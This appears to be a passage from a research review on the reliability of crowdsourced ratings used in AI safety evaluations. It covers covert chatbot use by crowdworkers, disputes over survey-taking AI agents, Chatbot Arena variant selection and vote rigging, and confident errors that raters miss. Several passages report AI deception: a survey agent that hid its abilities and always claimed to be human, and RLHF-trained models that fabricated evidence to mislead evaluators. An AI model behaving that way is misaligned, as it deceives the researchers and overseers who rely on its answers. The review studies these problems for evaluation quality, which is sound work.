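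Asking people directly is a poor way to find out whether they use AI in studies. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked outright, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. The rest took a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true, so nobody can identify an individual's answer. This produced an estimate of 14%. But 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of them had used it on a study, the same share as among the donors, the true figure would be at least 43%. Unless the donors were unusually heavy users, many people seem to have forgotten, not counted a minor use, or kept quiet even when their answer was hidden. Few people admit to using AI within a particular study either. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of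 AI use admitted it. None of the 150 Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's surveys did.

### AI help in conversations and ratings

None of these studies reports a separate rate for conversations with an assistant, or for the contractors whom AI companies hire to train and evaluate models. The 127,000 studies in the Prolific records probably include some chatbot evaluations, but Sehgal and colleagues didn't analyze them separately. For now, the rate in assistant evaluations can only be inferred.

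The rate of AI assistance in multi-turn evaluations may well exceed 1%, because Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks, and these evaluations are often both. Xu and Malkin did not see this pattern in their survey, where they flagged 1 of 50 people in a ten-minute version and 4 of 50 in a five-minute version. But those samples are too small to contradict a pattern found in hundreds of thousands of submissions, and both versions had the same hourly pay, so the comparison did not test the effect of a higher hourly rate.

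Heavier ChatGPT users were also more likely to use it on studies, with each standard-deviation increase in daily use roughly doubling the odds that a submission was assisted. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the regular chatbot users who best represent an assistant's real users are also the participants most likely to use a chatbot to complete the study.

The task itself may discourage participants from using AI, because typing "what about side effects?" takes less effort than getting a question from a chatbot in another window, and pressing a rating button takes even less. But some participants do use AI even in tasks that ask for ratings or opinions. In the Prolific records, 53% of AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers in a fixed format, and 55% involved personal matters such as attitudes, preferences or evaluations. For assistant evaluations,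 a rate of AI use of a few percent seems plausible, but it could vary a lot between studies.

When a chatbot writes the participant's messages, one model is testing another. An AI-written message can also do more damage in a conversation than in a survey. An AI-written survey answer leaves the other answers intact, but each reply in a conversation depends on what came before, so a single message pasted in the second turn can change everything after it.

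Xu and Malkin's results suggest how such messages would differ. On an open question about how drone operators should handle personal data, suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and mentioned four themes, while other answers had 12 words and one theme. Messages like the longer ones would often give an assistant a full and orderly account of the problem, but real users leave things out. If an assistant gives dangerous advice when someone forgets to mention their other medicines, a thorough question written by a chatbot could hide that failure.

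AI help can also distort the ratings. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 annotators on Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Annotators who worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels chose 40% of them, compared with 81% to 87% among annotators who saw the suggestions first, depending on how they were displayed.

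Schroeder and colleagues then treated the annotators' labels as the right answers and graded GPT-4 against them. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. The scores rose because seeing a model's suggestions moved the annotators' labels towards that model's, not because either model had improved.

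Estimates of how common a label was also changed when annotators had suggestions. Unaided annotators applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, and annotators with suggestions applied it to 19. In a safety evaluation, a shift of that size in the label "harmful" would change the published failure rate almost fivefold.

Researchers cannot detect this from agreement between raters. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels in advance, the share that all five annotators accepted rose from 8% to 38%. A researcher relying on reliability statistics would see this as an improvement.

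The exact numbers don't apply to covert AI use, because Schroeder and colleagues showed the suggestions openly and on every item. A participant who secretly consults a chatbot may do so only once or twice. But if a participant asks a chatbot whether a reply is safe, the chatbot may miss the same failures as the assistant under test, especially if one company made both, and the rating would then not reflect those failures.

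Xu and Malkin also found that participants they suspected of using AI answered multiple-choice questions differently. These participants were more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules on data. Their answers may have come from chatbots or from careless clicking. In either case, people who answer like this could report fewer problems with an assistant.

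If AI-assisted answers only add noise, a low rate of assistance distorts results only slightly. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation by Asher and colleagues (2026) in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. This matches simple dilution, since 90% of 0.40 is 0.36. Similarly, if 10% of participants let a chatbot fill in their ratings and it never reported harm, a true failure rate of 2% would appear as 1.8%. If 1% of participants did so, it would appear as 1.98%.

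The error doesn't always go in that direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite another projection, by Westwood and Frederick, in which AI help with 4.4% of responses inflates a result by 2.3 percentage points. An error of that size would be more than twice as large as any failure rate below 1%.

### The dispute over agents

The argument over AI agents began in earnest with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it a randomly drawn age, education, income and home state for each run, along with a memory of its earlier answers. He tested it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, which are questions with a known right answer that researchers use to find people who aren't reading. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

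The agent also hid its abilities. Researchers sometimes include tasks that are easy for a language model but beyond most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, and the agent declined 98% of them. When asked directly whether it was human, it always said it was. Westwood concluded that a coherent answer is no longer evidence that a respondent is human. Today's models are much more capable than o4-mini, which strengthens this part of his argument.

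But Westwood measured what an agent can do when someone gives it a survey, not how many agents take part in real studies, and he acknowledges that no precise measure of that exists. Rothschild and colleagues base their objection on this gap, noting that his agent never had to create a platform account, build a credible history, or evade systems that look for suspicious patterns across many studies. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, compares the difference to that between robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that nobody can check the result because Westwood withheld his code.

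The critics have interests in the matter, since they include Gordon, the Prolific employee, and Rothschild, the former adviser. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026. Their objection is still sound, but it applies best to autonomous accounts. A real person with a verified identity and a long history can delegate a study to an AI agent, and many of the hurdles the critics list won't stop that person.

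Ordinary commercial agents sometimes refuse to complete surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity to complete versions of their drone survey, 90 times each. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the basic version in 17 of 30 attempts, but never completed the version that asked for answers from real people, also in 30 attempts. Perplexity's agent completed the basic version 21 times and the version asking for real people 7 times. The agents disclosed that an AI had helped in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Instructions to avoid detection made them less likely to complete the basic survey.

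This probably deters casual cheats, but it won't stop someone who builds a custom agent, as Westwood did. Newer agents may also behave differently from those available in February.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms to measure how many were AI agents (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*). An automated check of each respondent's browser environment, supported by six behavioural signs, flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged respondents gave poor answers that looked like those of older scripted bots. Real chatbots that the team ran through the survey outscored people on almost every measure of quality.

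According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool, two of the study's authors work for Prolific, and a third once advised it. Gordon said the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to join the project, objected that outsiders can't verify the claims because Prolific hasn't let them test the tool.

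Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They developed tests that distinguished three AI agents from people verified as human, then gave the tests to participants on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform. The Association for Psychological Science reports failure rates of 6% for Prolific, 10% for CloudResearch and about 40% for Mechanical Turk.

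The two studies measure different things. The Prolific tool checks for software controlling the browser, so it should not flag people who copy answers from a chatbot by hand. Failing the tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* doesn't prove that a participant is an agent, since 2.4% of people who took them in person also failed. If people online fail at the same rate and the tests catch every agent, a 6% failure rate implies that about 3.7% of Prolific participants were agents. People may be less careful at home than with a researcher present, which would make the true share lower.

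The Prolific result is uncertain because a tool that flags none of 124 people could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%. Every detection outside Mechanical Turk could therefore be a false alarm. The tool could also miss agents designed to evade it. Its test included 25 surveys from each of only five systems, one of them Prolific's own.

Other evidence suggests that few Prolific respondents are AI agents. A study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), compared Prolific respondents with 240 runs of AI agents. Of the respondents, 98% passed a video-based attention check, compared with only 17% of the agents. Even if every human passed, so that all the failures came from agents like these, agents would make up only about 2.4% of the respondents.

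All three studies are therefore consistent with a share of at most a few percent on Prolific in early 2026, and it may well have been below 1%. The figure is less certain for other platforms, and it may not last. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead, so a developer who publishes a safety claim now shouldn't assume that last spring's figure still holds.

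Even if only 1% of participants are AI agents, they can distort the results when failures are rare. In 1,000 sessions with a failure rate of 1 in 200, there would be ten agents and five harmful sessions. The agents would barely change the measured failure rate if they never reported harm, but they would double it if half of them reported harm that hadn't happened. False reports are plausible because an agent may recognise a safety study and produce the incidents it expects the researchers to want. Westwood's agent correctly guessed the purpose of an experiment on support for military strikes in 85–96% of trials.

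### Deterring and detecting AI use

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* found that asking directly, and also showing the source text as an image so that workers couldn't copy it, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. A gentler request to summarise the text "in your own words" made little difference. Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to agree to work without AI and flagged none of 50 for using it, compared with 4 of 50 without the request, but this difference could be chance. Still, the request is easy to add, and it also turned away most of the commercial agents.

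Stronger measures have side effects. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Useless replies also became a problem, with 29% of participants giving answers such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. Blocking also means that researchers can no longer use pasting as a sign of AI use. In an assistant evaluation, it would make the conversations less realistic too, since real users often paste in emails, code and test results.

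Recording what participants do is less intrusive than blocking it. Researchers who build their own chat window can log every paste and keystroke. Xu and Malkin compared such records with the judgement of two people who read the answers for signs of AI. The records flagged 80% of the participants whom the readers suspected, plus 11 whom the readers had thought genuine. Suspected AI users took longer than other participants, so a filter for very fast answers would have missed them.

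Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a pilot had copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI, so this figure is an upper bound on AI use on that page. In the main study, they blocked pasting and added several bot checks. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste, and fewer than 3% triggered any single bot check. However, a few participants who had passed every check submitted identical nonsensical answers.

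Researchers also can't use typing records to tell whether a participant consulted a chatbot in another window before choosing a rating, because the choice is recorded only as a click. Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers can't catch this either, because it examines only free text. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions involved answers in a fixed format.

Specialised checks detect agents far better than ordinary attention checks do. *Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps* describes one approach, which uses visual puzzles that people solve easily and current models don't. The companies also sell their own tools. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* that the company's bot check was 100% accurate in internal testing, and promises customers double the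 cost of any response in which an agent is detected. CloudResearch reports similar results from a test with more than 500 agent responses and more than 500 human ones.

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional checks | 2.3% | not given | *Cognitive Traps* |
| Visual puzzles | 97.1% | 4.1% | *Cognitive Traps* |
| Video attention check | 83% | 2% at most | Çelebi and colleagues |
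| Prolific's bot check | 125 of 125 | 0 of 124 | Prolific |
| CloudResearch's system | 100% | under 1% | CloudResearch |

The last two rows come from companies that profit from good results. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, points out that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against someone actively trying to beat them.

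Even an accurate check flags mostly people when agents are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 participants are agents. The visual puzzles would catch 97 of them, but at a false-positive rate of 4.1% they would also flag about 406 of the 9,900 people, so about four out of five flagged participants would be human. Removing everyone flagged could make the sample less representative, for example if people with poor eyesight fail the puzzles more often. It would be safer to review each flagged session and report the assistant's failure rate with and without the flagged participants.

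A worker's record across many studies could reveal more about AI use than any check within one study, but the approval rate that researchers normally filter by is almost useless for this purpose. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers had approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, against 99.7% of the others. Researchers also approved all 60 reviewed submissions in which the instructions had explicitly banned AI. A worker could therefore use AI against instructions hundreds of times and still pass a filter that requires a 95% approval rate.

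Platforms are better placed than individual researchers to identify workers who use AI, because they can combine warning signs from every study a worker completes. Since 21 of the 408 workers produced most of the assisted submissions, removing a few accounts could in principle prevent most of the problem. However, Sehgal and colleagues identified those workers only afterwards, from private chat histories that no platform can see. A platform would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as paste records and suspicious text, and it would learn little from researchers who pay for every submission without reporting problems.

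## Attention, pay and manipulation

Crowdworkers who don't use a chatbot to produce their answers can still give poor ones, and the usual flat payment gives them a reason to rush. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues paid about £2.25 for a typical 15-minute session. If everyone receives the same payment, a participant who finishes in eight minutes earns almost £17 an hour. Few studies pay more for accurate ratings, often because questions such as which assistant was more trustworthy have no known right answer.

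The main penalty workers face is rejection, which means they aren't paid and their approval rate falls. Many studies use that rate to decide who can take part. Workers therefore have a reason to give answers that look acceptable, whether or not they are accurate. The threat is also fairly weak, since researchers approved more than 99% of the submissions in the Prolific records that Sehgal and colleagues examined.

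Many participants still do more than they have to. In HUMAINE, the median conversation was twice the required length.

### Careless people mistaken for bots

In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses to a questionnaire they ran on Mechanical Turk came from humans. The Association for Psychological Science describes two rebuttals. In one, Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich, objected that Webb and Tangney had used raw data without basic quality checks, counted people who never finished, and treated failed attention checks as proof of a bot, although people fail such checks at similar rates. He also thought the task was long, boring and badly paid.

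In a series of studies between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman of CloudResearch and his colleagues investigated who was producing the bad data. They showed pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96% of the problematic respondents gave the Indian name. These respondents also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people generally do. When the team invited suspected bots to video interviews, people turned up. Many spoke little English, and some belonged to online groups that traded worker accounts and advice on getting into surveys. Litman's company sells protection against such respondents, but that commercial interest does not easily explain the interview results.

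The problematic respondents also said "yes" more often than "no", perhaps because a "yes" often qualifies people for further studies. This is a serious problem when researchers are measuring something rare. In 2020, an online study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, and replication attempts found serious problems with the data quality. A safety evaluation that asks "Did the assistant say anything harmful?" has the same weakness. If 5% of participants say "yes" to everything, a harmless assistant will appear to fail in 5% of sessions.

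Litman suggests asking about impossible events, such as a meal at a fictional restaurant. In a text-only chat study, researchers could ask whether the assistant had played any music.

Data quality has differed greatly between platforms. In *Data Quality in Online Human-Subjects Research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey to 2,729 people from five sources. Participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read. A high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 through the survey company Qualtrics. These prices are out of date, but when Zhang and colleagues tested for AI agents in 2026, Prolific, CloudResearch and Mechanical Turk came out in the same order. Sulik expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

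### One task that 24% passed and another that removed 1.6%

A good platform doesn't guarantee good ratings of AI output. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 Prolific workers to find errors in short, AI-written hotel advertisements by comparing them with longer descriptions. They admitted only native English speakers from the United Kingdom or the United States with approval rates above 90%, and they ran three pilots first. They paid £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing two attention checks. In one check, the advertisement mentioned views across the Hudson River, although the hotel was in Dubai according to its description.

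Only 24% of the workers passed. Many had marked too many passages as errors, and when the company's experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as false, and the problem was worse with longer descriptions. After spending almost £800, they concluded that crowdworkers are unsuited to tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgements.

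In HUMAINE, by contrast, Petrova and colleagues removed fewer than 1.6% of participants. Both studies used Prolific, but they checked for different things. HUMAINE's monitor checked participants' messages for problems such as abrupt changes of topic and attempts to game the system. The 1.6% excludes participants who received only one or two warnings, each of which came with advice on how to improve. The monitor also couldn't detect whether participants had read the assistants' replies before rating them, so someone could ask six sensible questions, skim the answers and choose a winner at random.

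The tasks also differed in difficulty, since chatting about a topic of one's choice is easy and sometimes enjoyable, while checking ten advertisements line by line is tedious. Requiring workers to pass two checks lowers the rate further. If they passed each hotel check independently, 24% passing both would mean that about 49% passed each one. An earlier, simpler task with the same kind of advertisement used a single check with an obvious error, and 19 to 22 of the 30 raters for each item (63% to 73%) passed.

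HUMAINE's ratings contain some evidence against widespread careless clicking. Ties were common on safety but rare for the overall winner, and a participant who chose "tie" just to finish would probably have done so on both. This kind of carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the safety ties. Random choices between the two models are harder to rule out, because they look like real preferences.

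The hotel study is more worrying for safety evaluations, because finding a wrong medicine dose in a long reply is more like checking an advertisement than choosing the more pleasant of two chats. The study also shows that tired or confused raters can report harms that didn't occur, as well as miss ones that did.

### Excluding participants who fail

Researchers commonly discard everyone who fails an attention check, but Sulik points out that conscientious people also have moments of inattention. If attentive participants miss each check 5% of the time, a study that excludes people for a single miss will lose about 10% of them with two checks and 23% with five.

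People who fail attention checks may differ from those who pass. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, found that passing was correlated with politically relevant characteristics, so excluding everyone who failed made the results harder to generalise. They recommend measuring attention with several questions and reporting results at different levels of attention.

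Excluding participants who fail attention checks can bias a safety claim. Someone who reads slowly or has limited English may fail a check about a long passage, and may also be more likely to misunderstand an assistant's warning. Removing such people makes the ratings look cleaner and can make the assistant look safer than it is for its real users. Researchers could keep these participants' conversations even if their ratings are unreliable, because other raters can read and rate the transcripts.

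It helps to choose the exclusion rule before seeing the ratings. Otherwise researchers can try several reasonable rules and keep the one that gives the lowest failure rate.

### Pay, bonuses and training

Paying more doesn't reliably produce better judgements. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, varied what Mechanical Turk workers earned for putting images in order and solving word puzzles. Better-paid workers did more work, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate didn't make them feel better paid.

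Bonuses for accuracy have a better record on some tasks. In randomised experiments, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015) found that these bonuses improved quality when extra effort could produce a better answer and the bonus was large enough to notice. They made no difference on other tasks.

A bonus could therefore persuade a rater to read a long reply to the end or look up a dose. It won't help someone who has read everything and still doesn't recognise the danger. It also requires known answers, so researchers can pay it only on items they have already judged. We can't tell whether the bonus in the hotel study helped, because every worker was offered one. A bonus for catching planted errors may encourage false alarms if researchers don't penalise them.

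Short training has produced disappointing results. In *All That's "Human" Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked people whether a person or OpenAI's GPT-3 had written a passage, and untrained evaluators did no better than chance. The researchers tried training evaluators with detailed instructions, annotated examples or paired examples, but the best method reached only 55% accuracy, and the improvement across stories, news and recipes was not significant. Recognising harmful advice is a different skill and may be easier to teach, but a page of instructions doesn't guarantee that evaluators will learn it.

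### Trying to please the researcher

Participants may also give the answers they think the researcher wants. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) tested this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling some of them what the researchers expected. This information didn't change the results, and even paying participants to match the expectations didn't consistently do so.

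This is reassuring for comparisons between two anonymous assistants, where participants cannot know which one the researcher favours. It is less reassuring for studies of a single, named assistant. Participants can try to help by reporting no problems if they believe the developer hopes for a clean record, or by finding some if they have been told to "help make AI safer".

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports how far participants' answers moved when researchers told them which answer they were hoping for. Across 11 standard tasks, the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A shift of that size is small on an opinion scale, but it could exceed the entire rate of a rare harm. If 1% of sessions are harmful, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no harm report is about 10 percentage points, so the shift would be 1.3 points. Developers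 could measure this risk in their own evaluations by telling one random group of raters that they expect problems and another that they expect none.

### Unpaid votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids the incentives of paid work by relying on unpaid visitors. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better reply or declares a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023, and visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

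Arena's voters are self-selected, and little is known about them. The site, then called LMArena, told users that their votes were anonymous and not linked to identifying information. Judging by their requests, the group probably includes a larger share of programmers than the public does. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in its agent mode, where models carry out work in several steps. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, and debugging code made up another 8.9%. Still, people who bring their own problems are often well placed to judge the solutions.

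Visitors have no financial reason to rush, but they have no particular reason to be careful either. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, make this point about ChatGPT, which sometimes asks users to choose between two replies. Attention checks don't work there because users write their own prompts, so the company has no known right answers. Cai and Li try to infer attention from the votes themselves. If a share *p* of all people would prefer model A's reply, their formula for the probability that a particular user votes for A is

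$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a careful choice. If 70% of people would prefer A, a user with η of 0.5 votes for A 60% of the time. Careless votes therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

Votes alone aren't enough to estimate η and *p* separately. A user who votes for A 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) when *p* is 0.6, or mostly guessing (η = 0.2) when everyone prefers A. Cai and Li suggest estimating *p* from a few tens of examples labelled by engineers or language experts. Their main analysis also assumes that *p* is on average the same for every user. If it isn't, a careful user with unusual tastes looks careless, and the filter may remove the minority views that a safety team needs. Cai and Li propose grouping similar users to reduce this problem.

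### Private tests and published scores

Arena's scores follow the convention in chess, where a lead of *d* points corresponds to a win probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that the models in seventh to tenth place were only two points apart in the ranking for 16–22 November 2026. It added that models within the margin of error count as tied. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes, while the margin of error with 1,000 votes is about 22 points either way for a model that wins half its contests.

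*The Leaderboard Illusion* examines what happens when a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best. Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. The team identified 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4's release in 2025, and ten from Google. They also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

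Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error of the two scores overlapped, but that overlap is also why choosing the best score is a problem. If 27 identical models each received 1,000 votes, the highest score would on average be about 22 points above the models' true level by chance.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for 50 identical models gives 14 points, so Arena's estimate seems reasonable for the part of the gain that comes from luck. That part also shrinks as new votes arrive after release.

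Fresh votes don't remove the advantage that comes from real differences between variants. The developer picks the variant that voters like best, and its higher score persists. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. For safety, it is a benefit only if voters prefer the safer variant. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Maverick reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one the public could use.

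Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording was unclear.

The site's current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from 30 April 2026. They adopt some of the critics' recommendations but not the most important one.

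| Recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Rule at Arena |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer sees the scores of unreleased models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Any developer may test several, within Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or outclassed on price and quality |
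| Show the pairs with the most uncertain results | Public models usually have equal chances, with more exposure for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list records them |

If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model from testing, but not a public one. They can also choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A score can therefore reflect instructions that other users of the same model don't have.

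Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and this business reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October, Arena added an alignment ranking. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026), it covers models that take actions nobody requested, misattribute statements, or falsely report finishing a task. Developers now have a reason to seek a high rank for safety as well as for popularity.

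Selective publication would distort a claimed failure rate more than a ranking. Suppose an assistant fails in 0.5% of sessions and its developer runs ten crowd studies of 1,000 sessions each. The chance that at least one study finds two or fewer failures is about 73%. The developer could then publish only that study and report a failure rate of 0.2% or less, even with honest participants and correct arithmetic. Readers can rule this out only if the developer registers its studies in advance or discloses all of them.

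### Manipulated votes

Open voting also allows people to vote dishonestly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena that had no bot protection or other defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) showed that rigged votes could raise a chosen model's position in simulations. The most effective methods also rigged votes in contests where that model didn't appear, because the ranking's statistical model makes each score depend on the others.

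When scores are close, a small group of voters could change a model's rank. A model with 5,000 votes and as many wins as losses would gain about two points from 30 extra wins, enough to move from tenth place to seventh in the November ranking. The effect is the same whether the voters are cheating or are loyal to a brand they recognise from its style.

Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results. When a forum user claimed to have manipulated votes, the operators replied that someone who tries this might not notice the site filtering out their votes. The pseudonymous writer gwern pointed out that the operators hadn't said they had blocked this attempt, although the user had described it in detail. The simulations don't show how many real votes are dishonest either, only how dishonest votes could affect a ranking.

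## Whether raters recognise unsafe behaviour

A participant who reads every reply and answers honestly can still give an unsafe assistant a good rating. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice about stopping antidepressants, and three people try it. The first asks for a pasta recipe and never sees the problem. The second asks how to come off her tablets, gets a schedule that is much too fast, and doesn't know enough to object. The third says he wants to quit tonight because he is sick of the side effects, and he gives the assistant top marks after it praises his courage.

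All three raters report no harm. The harmful behaviour never arose in the recipe chat, the woman couldn't recognise it, and the man liked it. A developer who sees only the ratings can't tell these reasons apart, and each needs a different remedy. More conversations about medication would help if nobody has raised the subject. A pharmacist could spot the problem with the woman's schedule by reading the transcript. Asking the man to pay closer attention wouldn't help, because he read every word.

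Ratings can't show whether people recognise unsafe behaviour if the assistants never behave unsafely. The absence of such behaviour may explain much of HUMAINE's 65% tie rate on safety. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had the same problem. Prolific workers checked 900 texts, most of them AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. They marked fewer than 1% of the texts as harmful, and the researchers dropped harmfulness from their next experiment. With so few cases, the study couldn't show whether workers are good at spotting harm.

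### Errors that confident writing hides

Factual errors were common enough for Hosking and colleagues to study properly. When the researchers inserted a reply written for a different prompt, workers scored it below the genuine reply more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. The instructions also told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, and median pay was over £13 an hour.

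In the second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write in different styles, such as cautious or assertive. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of these replies for errors, and the researchers checked 300. The table shows the share of replies that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Style of reply | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
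| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. They considered the assertive replies the most accurate, while the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and each of their percentages comes from only about 50 to 60 replies. Chance may therefore explain part of their ranking, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

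Because the workers missed a larger share of errors when the writing was more confident, their ratings could rank assistants in the wrong order. A developer could reduce the number of reported errors by making its assistant sound more confident, even if the actual number of errors went up.

Workers' general impressions also affected their answers to specific questions. They marked the misplaced replies as less factual, although putting a reply under the wrong prompt doesn't make its facts false. The opposite could happen with a safety question at the end of a pleasant chat, if raters overlook a specific fault because they have a good impression of the assistant.

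The models in that experiment date from 2023. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training can make errors harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people rating replies. Developers train one model to predict those ratings, then train the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly. If people give high ratings to answers that merely look right, the assistant may learn to produce more of them.

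Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them three minutes per question. The readers saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on tests they wrote.

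Readers accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% to 70% after it, depending on the version of the experiment. Programmers accepted 30% of the faulty programs before and 48% after. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, and the evaluators weren't making less effort. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs also tended to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

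Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in how the original paper's models were trained. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward without becoming more accurate. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

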